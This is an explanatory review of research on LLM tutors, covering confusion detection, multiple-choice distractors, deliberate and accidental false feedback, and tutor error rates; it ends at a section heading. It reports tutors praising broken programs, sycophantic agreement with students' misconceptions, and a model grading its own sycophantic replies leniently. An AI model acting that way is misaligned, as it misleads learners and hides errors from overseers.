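A text tutor can look for indirect signs instead. In the AutoTutor studies, confusion was more likely when:

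- the reply was slow, short or weak in content
- it had few linking words such as "because" or "hence", so that the ideas didn't connect
- it contained more words like "block", "constrain" and "stop"
- the student wrote something like "Please repeat" or "I don't care" instead of attempting an answer
- the student was early in the session, or on one of the first few attempts at a question
- the tutor had just given a vague hint or said that an answer was wrong.

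None of these signs is reliable alone. A slow, short reply might come from a student who is thinking hard, typing on a phone or watching television. With a camera, a tutor could also look for a lowered brow and tightened eyelids, which accompanied confusion in AutoTutor users. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) describes an LLM tutor that uses facial expressions, but in its test conversations, a language model played the student and picked a video of a face for each turn. These tests don't show whether the tutor can read a real student's expressions, or whether students would accept being watched.

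People seem to be more open about their confusion with chatbots like ChatGPT than with the tutoring system AutoTutor. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes undergraduates writing "i dont get what this does" and "isnt it B? Not sure". One likely reason is that AutoTutor asked most of the questions, while people usually go to ChatGPT for explanations.

LLMs can label large numbers of messages like these. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) examines PyTutor, a Socratic programming tutor that 261 students used at three American institutions. Three LLMs labelled the emotion in each message, and the researchers used the most common label. By this count, students were confused in 22% of their messages and frustrated in 9%. But the researchers had no human labels to compare these with,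 so the percentages could be far off.

Using three models instead of one doesn't solve that problem. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classify why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from online maths tutoring, with options including uncertainty, a slip and a misunderstanding of the concept. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human verdict. They found misunderstandings too readily and tended to give a diagnosis even when the excerpt had too little evidence for one. The task was hard for people too, since two trained raters disagreed on 29 of the excerpts before discussing them.

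A student who is still stuck is much easier to recognise. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,851 exchanges between students on a university AI course and a chatbot. They counted a student as confused if a message repeated the last question, rephrased the same confusion or contained the same error. On a sample of 150 exchanges, an LLM's confusion labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people (kappa 0.92 and 0.95). This method misses the first sign of trouble, because a student has to repeat something before it counts.

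Sharmin and colleagues then looked at what happened after 1,718 confused messages. In the next message, 26% of students were still confused and 12% seemed to have understood. The rest carried on without a clear sign either way. The 12% may be too high, since it includes students who changed the subject without saying they were still confused, some of whom had probably given up.

The chatbot's replies to confused students averaged 442 words. Students were less likely to show understanding after longer replies, and about twice as likely to show it after replies with an analogy, comparison or example (21%) as after replies without one (11%). Encouraging language made no detectable difference. These are only correlations, and harder questions probably led to both longer replies and more lasting confusion. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026), a separate analysis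 of the same chats, found that the style of reply mattered very little when students asked about concepts, but more when they seemed overloaded. In difficult debugging, for example, direct answers more often left the problem unresolved.

A tutor can therefore be fairly confident that a student who repeats a question is stuck, but much less confident about why. Cohn and colleagues recommend letting automated tutors remain uncertain instead of forcing a diagnosis. Even a correct diagnosis is useless if it doesn't change the tutor's reply, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* identifies this gap in the design of LLM tutors. When the reason matters, the tutor can ask a question that would help distinguish the likely explanations. If a student has written 2x + 2y = 200 twice, it could ask which pieces of fence the 2x stands for. A student who forgot about the river will probably name the two long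 sides and may spot the mistake while doing so, but one who memorised the formula won't know what to say.

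## Can a tutor use wrong answers without teaching them?

A multiple-choice question shows a student several wrong answers, and if the student picks one, that choice can help a tutor see what went wrong. But students sometimes remember a wrong answer and forget that it was wrong. How often this happens depends largely on how much they already know and what the tutor does after they choose.

### What a wrong option can reveal

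Test writers call the wrong options on a multiple-choice question distractors, or lures. A good distractor is the answer a student would reach by making a particular mistake. Suppose a tutor asks for 1/2 + 1/3 and offers 5/6, 2/5, 1/6 and 1/5. The correct answer is 5/6, because 1/2 is 3/6 and 1/3 is 2/6.

| Option | How a student might get it | What the tutor could reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | Converts both fractions to sixths and adds them, or guesses | "Yes. Where does the 5 come from?" |
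| 2/5 | Adds the tops and adds the bottoms | "You started with 1/2 and added something to it. Is 2/5 more than 1/2 or less?" |
| 1/6 | Multiplies the fractions, or changes the bottom to 6 and leaves 1 on top | "Sixths are a good choice here. How many sixths make 1/2?" |
| 1/5 | Adds the bottoms and leaves 1 on top | "If you eat half a pizza and then another third, could you have eaten only a fifth?" |

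A tutor shouldn't treat a wrong option as a diagnosis, because students can choose 1/6 for different reasons. A student who was looking for a common denominator only needs to convert the numerators. One who multiplied has mixed up two operations, and the tutor should say so if the question about sixths doesn't make that clear.

All three distractors in this set are smaller than 1/2, so a student can rule them out by estimating, without knowing how to add fractions. Replacing 1/5 with 4/6 would fix that. A student gets 4/6 by correctly converting 1/2 to 3/6 but wrongly converting 1/3 to 1/6.

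Even a correct choice is weak evidence that a student understands. One guess in four will be correct, and some students who pick 5/6 would also accept 2/5, because people can hold right and wrong ideas about the same thing at once. A tutor can check for this by asking about each option separately.

### How students learn wrong answers from tests

In *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, Roediger and Marsh (2005) gave people a multiple-choice test and later a general-knowledge test without options, warning them not to guess on the second test. People answered more questions correctly if those questions had also been on the first test. But the more wrong options, or lures, they had read, the smaller this benefit was and the more often they gave a lure as their answer. Learning a false answer from a test this way is called the negative suggestion effect.

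Cantor, Eslick and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple-choice tests stabilize access to marginal knowledge*, measured how often students gave right and wrong answers after a multiple-choice test. They asked 36 Duke University students general-knowledge questions without options and then looked only at the questions each student had failed. Half of the questions appeared on a multiple-choice test with five options and no feedback. Ten minutes later, the students answered 46% of those questions correctly, compared with 2% of the questions that hadn't been on the test. They gave one of the wrong options for 17% of the tested questions and 6% of the untested ones.

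This fits the conclusion in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing* (Marsh, Roediger and colleagues, 2007) that the benefits of multiple-choice tests outweigh the harm. The benefits appeared on harder conceptual questions as well as simple definitions.

The balance can differ for students who know nothing about the topic. Cantor and colleagues also asked questions about made-up facts, such as the home of a theatre company that never existed, and arbitrarily chose one option as the right answer. Ten minutes after the multiple-choice test, "right" answers to these questions had risen by 6 points and wrong ones by 13. Wrong answers rose more partly because four of the five options were wrong, but a beginner guessing at real five-option questions has the same odds.

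Adding more wrong options can make this worse. In *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, Butler and colleagues found that extra wrong options improved later memory when people had scored near the maximum on the multiple-choice test, and harmed it when they had scored lower. The high scorers had studied word lists and the others had read prose, so the material may explain some of the difference. Still, a tutor that uses multiple choice with a struggling student has good reason to offer two or three options instead of five.

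Showing students the correct answers reduces the harm. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects of multiple-choice testing* (Butler and Roediger, 2008), people read passages and took a multiple-choice test. Those who saw the correct answers immediately or after a delay later gave more right answers, and fewer of the test's wrong options, than those who got no feedback. In Cantor and colleagues' second experiment, 48 students saw the right answer for five seconds after some of the questions. Two days later, they answered 51% of those questions correctly, compared with 39% of the questions tested without feedback and 6% of questions that hadn't been on the first test.

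Students sometimes repeat wrong answers even after being corrected. In the experiments in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, people took true/false tests on material they had studied. Some later repeated the false statements, though at a low rate, even after the researchers had told them the statements were false and given them the correct information. Time also helps a little. In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, Fazio and colleagues found that the good and bad effects of a test had both shrunk after a week, but neither had disappeared.

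Marsh and colleagues attribute the lures that persisted to faulty reasoning rather than familiarity. If that is right, telling a student that 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6 may not be enough. A student who adds the numerators and adds the denominators will get 2/5 for that problem and 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4. The feedback should therefore also explain why that rule fails.

These experiments mostly compare taking a test with doing nothing. When Cantor and colleagues compared testing with studying the answers, the two worked about equally well. In a real university course, described in *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching*, multiple-choice practice did no better than restudying the material. Short-answer practice did better, as long as students could recall the answers. An LLM tutor can mark short answers, so it has less need for multiple choice than a teacher with 300 exam papers to mark.

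### When plausible options prompt useful thinking

Multiple choice has one advantage over open questions. To reject a plausible wrong option, students may have to remember what they know about it, and this can help them answer a different question later.

Little, Bjork and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges* with 96 undergraduates who had read passages about Yellowstone Park and Saturn. Some took a multiple-choice test on one passage, while others answered the same questions without options. One question asked for the park's tallest geyser, which is Steamboat Geyser, and the wrong options included Castle Geyser. Five minutes later, a final test without options also asked for the oldest geyser, which is Castle. On such related questions, students who had seen options scored 0.59 SD higher than those who hadn't. They did better whether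 or not they had received feedback.

Wrong options in a multiple-choice question have to be plausible to help students learn. Little and Bjork (2014), in *Optimizing multiple-choice tests as tools for learning*, asked students which outer planet astronomers had discovered by mathematical prediction (Neptune). Sometimes the wrong options were Uranus and Saturn, also outer planets, and sometimes they were Mercury and Mars, which a student can reject by knowing that they are inner planets. Students did better on later questions about a planet, such as which one orbits the Sun on its side (Uranus), only if it had been a plausible option. They were also no more likely to give a plausible option as a wrong answer later than an implausible one.

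Students in both studies had just read the facts they needed to reject the wrong options. A student who has never learned about the planets can't recall why Uranus is wrong. The studies also tested factual recall, which is quite different from learning a method in maths.

Some students don't consider the wrong options. *On the learning benefits of confidence-weighted testing* suggests a format in which people show how confident they are in the options, which may encourage more of them to consider the wrong ones. An LLM tutor can ask about a wrong option directly. If a student correctly chooses 5/6 for 1/2 + 1/3, the tutor could ask what they would have to do with the two fractions to get 1/6, one of the other options. The answer is to multiply them, so the distractor also helps the student practice multiplying fractions.

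### Worked solutions that contain a mistake

A tutor might turn the fractions question into an erroneous example by writing, "Sam says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/6. Find Sam's mistake, explain it and correct it." Sam changed both denominators to 6 but left the numerators alone. A student who finds the mistake has to explain why 1/2 equals 3/6, which they may never have had to put into words.

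Supporters of erroneous examples often draw on cascade theory, which *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* describes as a cycle of impasse, reflection and repair. The student gets stuck on the mistake, thinks about what went wrong, and then finds a step that works. Cognitive load theorists see more risk in erroneous examples, because a beginner has to follow the solution and look for a mistake at the same time.

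The decimals lessons in the previous section came from research by Deanne Adams, Bruce McLaren and colleagues. The benefit of the erroneous examples showed only in the later test, so a tutor that judged the lessons by a same-day quiz would have missed it.

Students who know more seem to gain more from wrong answers. In experiments Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl reported in 2007, a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems helped students with good prior knowledge solve unfamiliar problems. Students who knew less did better when the researchers marked the errors for them. According to *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, examples containing errors work in well-structured subjects such as maths, physics and chemistry when learners have suitable prior knowledge.

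Students can also learn how to study a mistake. In *Learning from errors?*, researchers trained some Chinese medical students to analyse erroneous examples in statistics. The trained students did better than the untrained ones on both an immediate test and a later one, and only the untrained students' scores fell significantly between the tests.

So a tutor should probably begin with a correct solution when a pupil is new to adding fractions. It could then show Sam's solution beside the correct one, with the faulty step marked, and only later ask the pupil to find a mistake without help.

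### Can a language model write good wrong answers?

An LLM can write distractors for almost any question in seconds. Predicting the mistakes students make is harder, because companies train models mainly to get answers right.

Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Foundational ASSIST* with 1.7 million answers from 5,000 pupils on ASSISTments, an American online maths platform. In one problem, a cook has 9 cups of chili powder, and each batch of spice mix needs 3/4 cup. The cook can make 12 batches, but one pupil wrote 27, perhaps after multiplying 9 by 3 and forgetting to divide by 4. Experienced maths teachers would recognise that mistake.

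The researchers asked four models with downloadable weights to identify the wrong option that pupils had chosen most often. The models got it right 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random guessing. When asked which wrong options pupils rarely chose, they did 15 points worse than guessing. Identifying these matters because a wrong option that nobody picks only makes the question longer to read. The researchers also had one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, predict whether pupils would answer correctly. It was right in 85.4% of the cases where they did and 12.6% of the cases where they didn't, so it greatly overestimated them. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so these figures may understate what the best ones can do.

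Predicting a particular student's mistake is harder still. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that if none of the options matches a student's own mistake, the student may guess, and the tutor learns nothing. The paper's system takes a student's past wrong answers and searches for chains of reasoning that would lead to each one. It summarises these as a list of misconceptions, which it uses to predict the student's next mistake. On maths questions from the platform Eedi, the best version predicted the exact wrong option a student had chosen 32.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% when the same model reasoned step by step without the search.

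A tutor can often avoid this problem by asking for an answer before it shows any options. If the student gets it wrong, the tutor can use that answer and doesn't have to predict one. Developers can also collect common wrong answers from many students and use them as distractors, if they have permission to use the data.

LLM-written distractors may also be too predictable. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) studied whether test writers unintentionally give away the answer by making it the most familiar option. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, someone who knows nothing might choose Paris because they have heard more about it. In science questions written by people, always choosing the option most common in Wikipedia beat random guessing by up to 9 points. The pattern was often similar when LLMs wrote the distractors,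 so the models were about as good as human writers at avoiding this clue.

Zotos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that different companies' models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. This suggests that switching models may add little variety to distractors, although the study wasn't about them. A student who meets the same few mistakes in every quiz could learn to recognise them as wrong without understanding the topic.

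The most damaging fault in a multiple-choice question is a "wrong" option that is actually correct. For 1/2 + 1/3, a model asked for common mistakes might generate 10/12, which students get by using 12 as the common denominator. But 10/12 equals 5/6, so if the tutor marks it wrong, a student who added the fractions correctly learns that two equal fractions are different. Software can prevent this in arithmetic by calculating the value of every option. Questions in words are harder to check because two options may both be defensible. Developers can have a second model judge each option separately, without seeing which is supposed to be right, and reject the question if that model accepts more than one. Students should also be able to argue for their choice, and the tutor should be able to correct its marking.

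### Judging a false statement and being told one

The answer 2/5 could appear in a list of options, in Sam's working, or in a tutor's reply, "Yes, 2/5 is right." In the first two cases, the student knows the answer may be wrong and has to decide whether it is, but in the third, the student has good reason to believe it.

*Memory and truth* shows how much harm false feedback can do. Its 24 participants answered factual questions, received true or false feedback, and were tested again. People who had first answered correctly got 99% right on the final test after true feedback and 69% after false feedback. Those who had first answered incorrectly got 56% right after true feedback and only 2% after false feedback. So people who already knew an answer usually kept it despite false feedback, while those who didn't know it, like the students who rely on a tutor most, had almost no protection.

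A tutor can still say false things inside an exercise if the student knows what the exercise is. It can play a pupil who adds fractions badly and ask the student to correct it, or present two characters who disagree, so the student can tell that at least one of them is wrong. If both characters confidently make the same mistake, as in some of the experiments in the previous section, the student has no such clue. The tutor then has to warn the student, for instance by saying beforehand that the characters sometimes get things wrong.

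The label has to be clear to the student as well as to the developer. A child who skips the introduction may take Sam's 2/6 as a model, and one who scrolls back the next day may see the wrong solution without the question that came with it. It is safer to mark the mistake beside the wrong solution once the student has finished, so that 2/6 doesn't look like a correct answer to someone rereading the conversation.

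### Should a tutor ever mislead students on purpose?

The best argument for misleading students is that it sometimes works, as it did for the students in the previous section who were confused by false feedback. A more practical argument is that chatbots make mistakes without warning, and students who know that the next reply is false aren't practising the alertness they will need.

Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, put that second argument into practice. They ran workshops in which 115 American students in grades 2 through 12 built their own chatbots by writing instructions, testing the chatbot and revising it. A separate model graded each set of instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but materially wrong. Students could stop this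 only by improving their instructions, and nothing on the screen showed that it was happening.

The researchers wanted to see how students notice and respond to unreliable answers, and a warning would have changed what they were studying. Parents gave written consent, the students agreed to take part, and a university ethics board approved the study. The workshops also taught students to look for false answers and gave the older ones a fact-checking tool. The study is therefore much easier to defend than a homework tutor that deliberately gives students false answers without warning them.

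After the workshops, the middle and high school students said they knew more about chatbots' false answers and felt more able to build trustworthy chatbots. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the hidden false replies contributed to these changes. Students might have learned as much from the lessons alone, or from false replies they had been warned about.

The false replies may also have taught the students something untrue about AI. One middle school student said that after the chatbot started making things up "a lot", they added a rule telling it always to double-check information, which "helped a lot". The rule may have worked, but more specific instructions could also have raised the student's grade and so switched off the system's false replies. In that case, the student saw what looked like evidence that a simple rule stops a chatbot from making things up, when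 the researchers' software had started and stopped the false replies. Correcting the individual false answers wouldn't correct that belief. Researchers who use this method should show students afterwards which replies the system changed and why.

Participants in an experiment usually stay until the researchers correct the false information, but a student using a tutor at home can close the app at any time. Suppose a tutor falsely tells students that their right answers are wrong, and one in ten logs off before the correction. If those students lost right answers at the rate found in *Memory and truth*, about three in every hundred students would forget or abandon something they knew. Frustrated students are probably the most likely to log off, and they also seem to gain least from being misled.

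Deliberate falsehoods also make a tutor's honest explanations less useful. A student who learns that the tutor sometimes lies for the student's own good has reason to doubt every correction. An expert can check what the tutor says, but a beginner learning fractions doesn't know enough to do that. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners adopted fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty. This suggests that a tutor could keep students alert more honestly by telling them when it isn't sure.

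Consent could answer some of these objections. An adult learner might agree to an hour in which the tutor makes three false statements for them to find. Because the learner knows the rules, this is closer to a game than to deception. A general clause in the terms of service doesn't have the same effect, since hardly anyone will remember it when the tutor tells them that 2/5 is correct. For children, a parent's permission makes a study more acceptable, but it doesn't help the child judge whether a particular reply is true.

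AI companies make a similar distinction in their guidelines for how models should behave. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude shouldn't tell even white lies. This rule covers sincere assertions, not role-play or other cases where both sides know that the words aren't Claude's own view. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to lie to users by default. Users could override this, for example by asking for role-play, but developers couldn't. Under that rule, a student could ask a tutor to play someone who gets fractions wrong, but the company that built the tutor couldn't instruct it to deceive the student.

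Teachers lose little by following the same rule. The pupils in the decimals study knew that their examples contained mistakes and still benefited from them, while the gains from secretly misleading students are uncertain outside the laboratory. A tutor should therefore attribute the wrong answers to Sam, tell the student that Sam may be mistaken, and show the correct answer on screen before the exercise ends.

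## What happens when an AI tutor misleads by mistake?

The researchers in the previous section who gave students false feedback knew which replies were false and could correct them. But LLM tutors make mistakes unintentionally, and often nobody is there to correct them.

In December 2025, 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 spent a lesson learning Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. Their voice tutor ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and could see their screens. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) compared 1,170 of the tutor's replies with recordings of the screens. The tutor made a central factual error in 17% of them, such as sending a child to the blue blocks for a "repeat" block that is orange. For 603 of the replies, the child's program contained a mistake, and the tutor missed it 61.5% of the time. Some of these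 replies were reasonable, because a tutor may deal with one thing at a time, but others praised programs that didn't work. One child told someone else in the room that when they told the tutor the program didn't run right, "it says that is great".

### Four kinds of mistake

A tutor can state a falsehood, praise a wrong answer, reject a right one, or agree with a misconception the student states. Students have trouble noticing each of these errors, but for different reasons.

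Suppose a student asks how to treat the side of the farmer's field along the river, and the tutor wrongly replies that it needs half as much fence. The student didn't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the reply with. The tutor's wording doesn't reveal the mistake either, since an LLM states true and false things with equal fluency. Jacobs and colleagues rated 98% of the Scratch tutor's replies as natural and clear, but only 64% as fully correct.

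If the tutor mistakenly tells a student that 2x + 2y = 200 is right, the reply fits what the student already believes. In D'Mello and Graesser's terms, there is no discrepancy, so the student doesn't become confused and has no reason to recheck the equation.

A student notices when the tutor rejects a right answer, but may decide that the tutor knows better. Tutors are most likely to reject correct answers that look unusual. For example, if a student uses x for the field's depth and y for its length, the correct equation is 2x + y = 200, but a tutor expecting x + 2y = 200 might mark it wrong.

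When an AI tutor agrees with a student's misconception, it may have been able to give the right answer until the student suggested a wrong one. Agreeing in this way is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The student mistakes the tutor's repetition of their own answer for a second opinion.

In some subjects, students can check a tutor's claims for themselves. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a chatbot that repeatedly failed to solve an exercise and then told the student that the faulty code they had to repair had no issues. A programming student can at least run the code and see whether it passes the tests, while a student working on the farmer's field at home may have only the tutor to rely on.

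### How often learners catch a chatbot's errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site much like an online course. They could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they wished. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

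Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). People who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

The 15% counts only reports, so it leaves out anyone who noticed an error and didn't press the button. There can't have been many such people, because scores fell by half. The study used errors that bore on what people were practising, so the drop shows how an error affects work on that point, not a whole course. The study was also a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups could account for part of the drop.

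Some participants checked a reply only if it contradicted what they knew, which is of little help to someone who knows nothing about the topic or misunderstands it. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

The errors affected some people more than others. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. Women, and people who knew less about statistics, lost more marks on the practice problems. Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests introducing such chatbots later in a course, after students have learned the basics. That would protect beginners from errors they can't detect, but it would take the tutor away from the students who get stuck most often.

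In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot wrote. Shorter replies helped people detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, people adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. If every reply sounds uncertain, learners can't tell which ones to doubt and may ignore good advice as well as bad.

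### An experiment in which students learned from false feedback

In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result. They gave 252 learners twelve maths problems and randomly assigned each learner to receive accurate feedback from an LLM, feedback with errors in half of the messages, feedback with errors in every message, or no feedback.

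The group that got errors in every message improved significantly, and by more than the group without feedback. These learners also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. The researchers think they noticed that something was wrong and studied the feedback more closely. In support of this, learners who got more errors rated the feedback as less accurate. If the researchers are right, the feedback was an accidental version of the erroneous examples described earlier.

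The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Students can easily notice that a tutor is unreliable when it is wrong every time, but they learn to trust one that is usually right, which makes them more likely to believe its occasional errors. Real tutors are closer to the second kind. So was the tutor that made errors in half of its messages, and the group that used it showed no significant improvement.

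The studies also used different comparisons. Steinbach and colleagues compared false feedback with no feedback, while Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with one that made no errors. A faulty tutor can be better than no tutor and still much worse than an accurate one. A maths explanation with one wrong step may show most of the method correctly, which is some help to a student who had no method.

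The maths result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Learners answered identical questions before and after the lesson, so the test didn't measure whether they could solve new problems. The published summary also contradicts itself on whether learners found the false feedback more useful or less. Still, the result suggests that errors do less damage when students can see them, which is a reason to make tutors' reasoning easy to check.

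### How often tutors make mistakes

In 2023, law students in Australia tried SmartTest, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and let its designers build in the questions and model answers. An average of 35 students used it in each of five rounds. The first three rounds asked about short criminal cases, such as whether the accused was guilty of theft. In those rounds, 40% to 54% of conversations contained inaccurate or misleading feedback, according to the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*. With simple short-answer questions, the rate fell to between 6% and 27%. Sometimes the chatbot affirmed a wrong answer and then gave the right one.

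These figures describe an old system. The researchers later tested newer models, including GPT-4.5 from 2025, on cases where the old system had given poor feedback, and found no consistent improvement. But because the test included only the old system's failures, it can't show how often the newer models fail overall.

Other researchers have since counted errors in several settings. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) checked feedback on a mock statistics exam. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that college teachers had set up. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed messages drafted by Google's LearnLM.

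| Tutor | When | How often it made factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on a statistics mock exam (Herklotz and colleagues) | 2024 | about 7% of 2,389 messages |
| Gemini voice tutor for Scratch (Jacobs and colleagues) | December 2025 | 17% of 1,170 replies |
| Teachers' own chatbots (Liu and colleagues) | 2025 to 2026 | 10.1% of 900 conversations |
| LearnLM drafts (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*) | reported in 2025 | 0.1% of 3,617 messages |

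The rates aren't directly comparable, because some count messages and others count whole conversations. If 7% of messages contain an error, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error in ten messages is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

So a rate of 7% per message could be as bad as the law chatbot's 40% to 54% per conversation. At 0.1% per message, the chance per conversation is only about 1%.

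The researchers also used different standards. Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, while the tutors in the LearnLM study flagged the errors they noticed in drafts.

The type of task matters too. Leading models can now solve problems far harder than school algebra, but a tutor has to work out what someone else has done, often from very little information. Before the Scratch lesson, a researcher tried the same tasks in a quiet room, using a good microphone and describing each mistake to the tutor. The tutor missed 15.7% of mistakes in that test and 61.5% in class, where half of the children's messages had six words or fewer. Google had replaced the model with a newer version between the two tests, so the classroom conditions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who tests a tutor only with clearly worded questions will probably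 underestimate its errors.

### Agreeing with a student's misconception

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's sycophancy affects beginners. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted bugs. For one program, students used a chatbot instructed to support whatever they believed. For the other, they used the same model without that instruction, and it usually corrected them.

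Students closed an average of 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the agreeable one. They also corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot. Yet 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two.

The study was small, and individual results varied enormously. Because the researchers told one chatbot to agree, the study can't show how common sycophancy is, but it shows how hard sycophancy is for a student to notice. In early trials, the two chatbots behaved much alike when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because the users hadn't stated a belief for the model to agree with. This is a problem for tutors that ask students to try first, since every attempt shows the model what the student thinks.

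A larger experiment suggests that a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 offered another sequence. When the chatbot had no instructions on how to choose its sequences, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the sequences came from a random list of even numbers.

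Suppose someone guesses that the numbers must be even and go up by two, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If only one in 50 sequences of even numbers went up by two, a person who thought the example was random should multiply the odds of their guess over the true rule by 50. After two such examples, the odds would have grown by a factor of 50 × 50 = 2,500. This reasoning is sound if the examples are random, but if the chatbot picked them to fit the guess, they are no evidence for it.

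This was a short puzzle, not a lesson, but tutors choose examples all the time. A pupil who thinks longer decimals are always larger will correctly say that 0.75 is more than 0.5 and 0.62 is more than 0.4. To expose the misconception, the tutor has to ask about a pair like 0.25 and 0.3, where the longer decimal is smaller. In the puzzle, people did somewhat better with an openly flattering chatbot (11.8%) than with the default chatbot, so removing praise from a tutor's replies won't solve this problem.

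*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) measured how often models give in to a student who argues. In 2,268 scripted conversations across six subjects, a student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception about 14% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so most often when the student pleaded ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"), at 18%, and least often when the student used advanced jargon out of place, at 8%. Claude did so least often when the student pleaded, at 9%, and most often when the student used jargon, at 18%. Both did so about one time in six when the student cited authority, such as their own notes.

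The true rate could be higher. Two models judged the replies, and the researchers decided the cases where the judges disagreed. GPT-5.2, as a judge, flagged none of its own replies. When the researchers rechecked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed, they reclassified 10 as sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the tested models gave in more than 20% of the time. No real students took part, so the study doesn't show how many would have kept believing the misconception.

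Training a model to teach doesn't remove the fault. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, the researchers' own Socratic tutor affirmed or failed to correct 40 false statements by students in its test conversations, and another Socratic model did so 83 times. *Check My Work?* (2025) argues that this could widen gaps between students, because those who know more can use the technology to move faster while it reinforces the misconceptions of others.

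### Do warnings help?

The simplest remedy is to tell students that the tutor can be wrong, but this doesn't convince all of them. The children in the Scratch lesson had watched a video explaining it, and 9 of the 23 still believed the tutor's answers were always correct.

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised algebra with a rule-based tutor that gave hints through a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes, while the others were only asked to read his messages carefully. The warned pupils requested 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. Both groups made a similar number of errors and took a similar amount of time.

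Maddox never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether warned pupils would catch one. Class cancellations also made many pupils miss the final test, and the researchers didn't report how much pupils learned. Still, it is hard to call the extra hints a success, because the pupils responded to hearing that Maddox was unreliable by asking it for more help.

Longer training has had limited effects too. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults rank items by importance for survival, first alone and then with GPT-4o. The more wrong items people put in their own list, the more appeared in the model's advice. Everyone then watched a video about sycophancy, and about half also learned to keep their assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. Afterwards, the model was less likely to place their wrong items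 at the same rank, but no less likely to include them. People's final rankings didn't improve significantly.

Expressing uncertainty about particular points seems more promising than the constant hedging that Li and colleagues tried. A Scratch tutor could say that it can't tell from the screen whether two blocks are connected, and ask the child to check. This works only when the model can detect its own uncertainty, so the child would get no warning when it is confidently wrong.

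### Checking a reply before the student sees it

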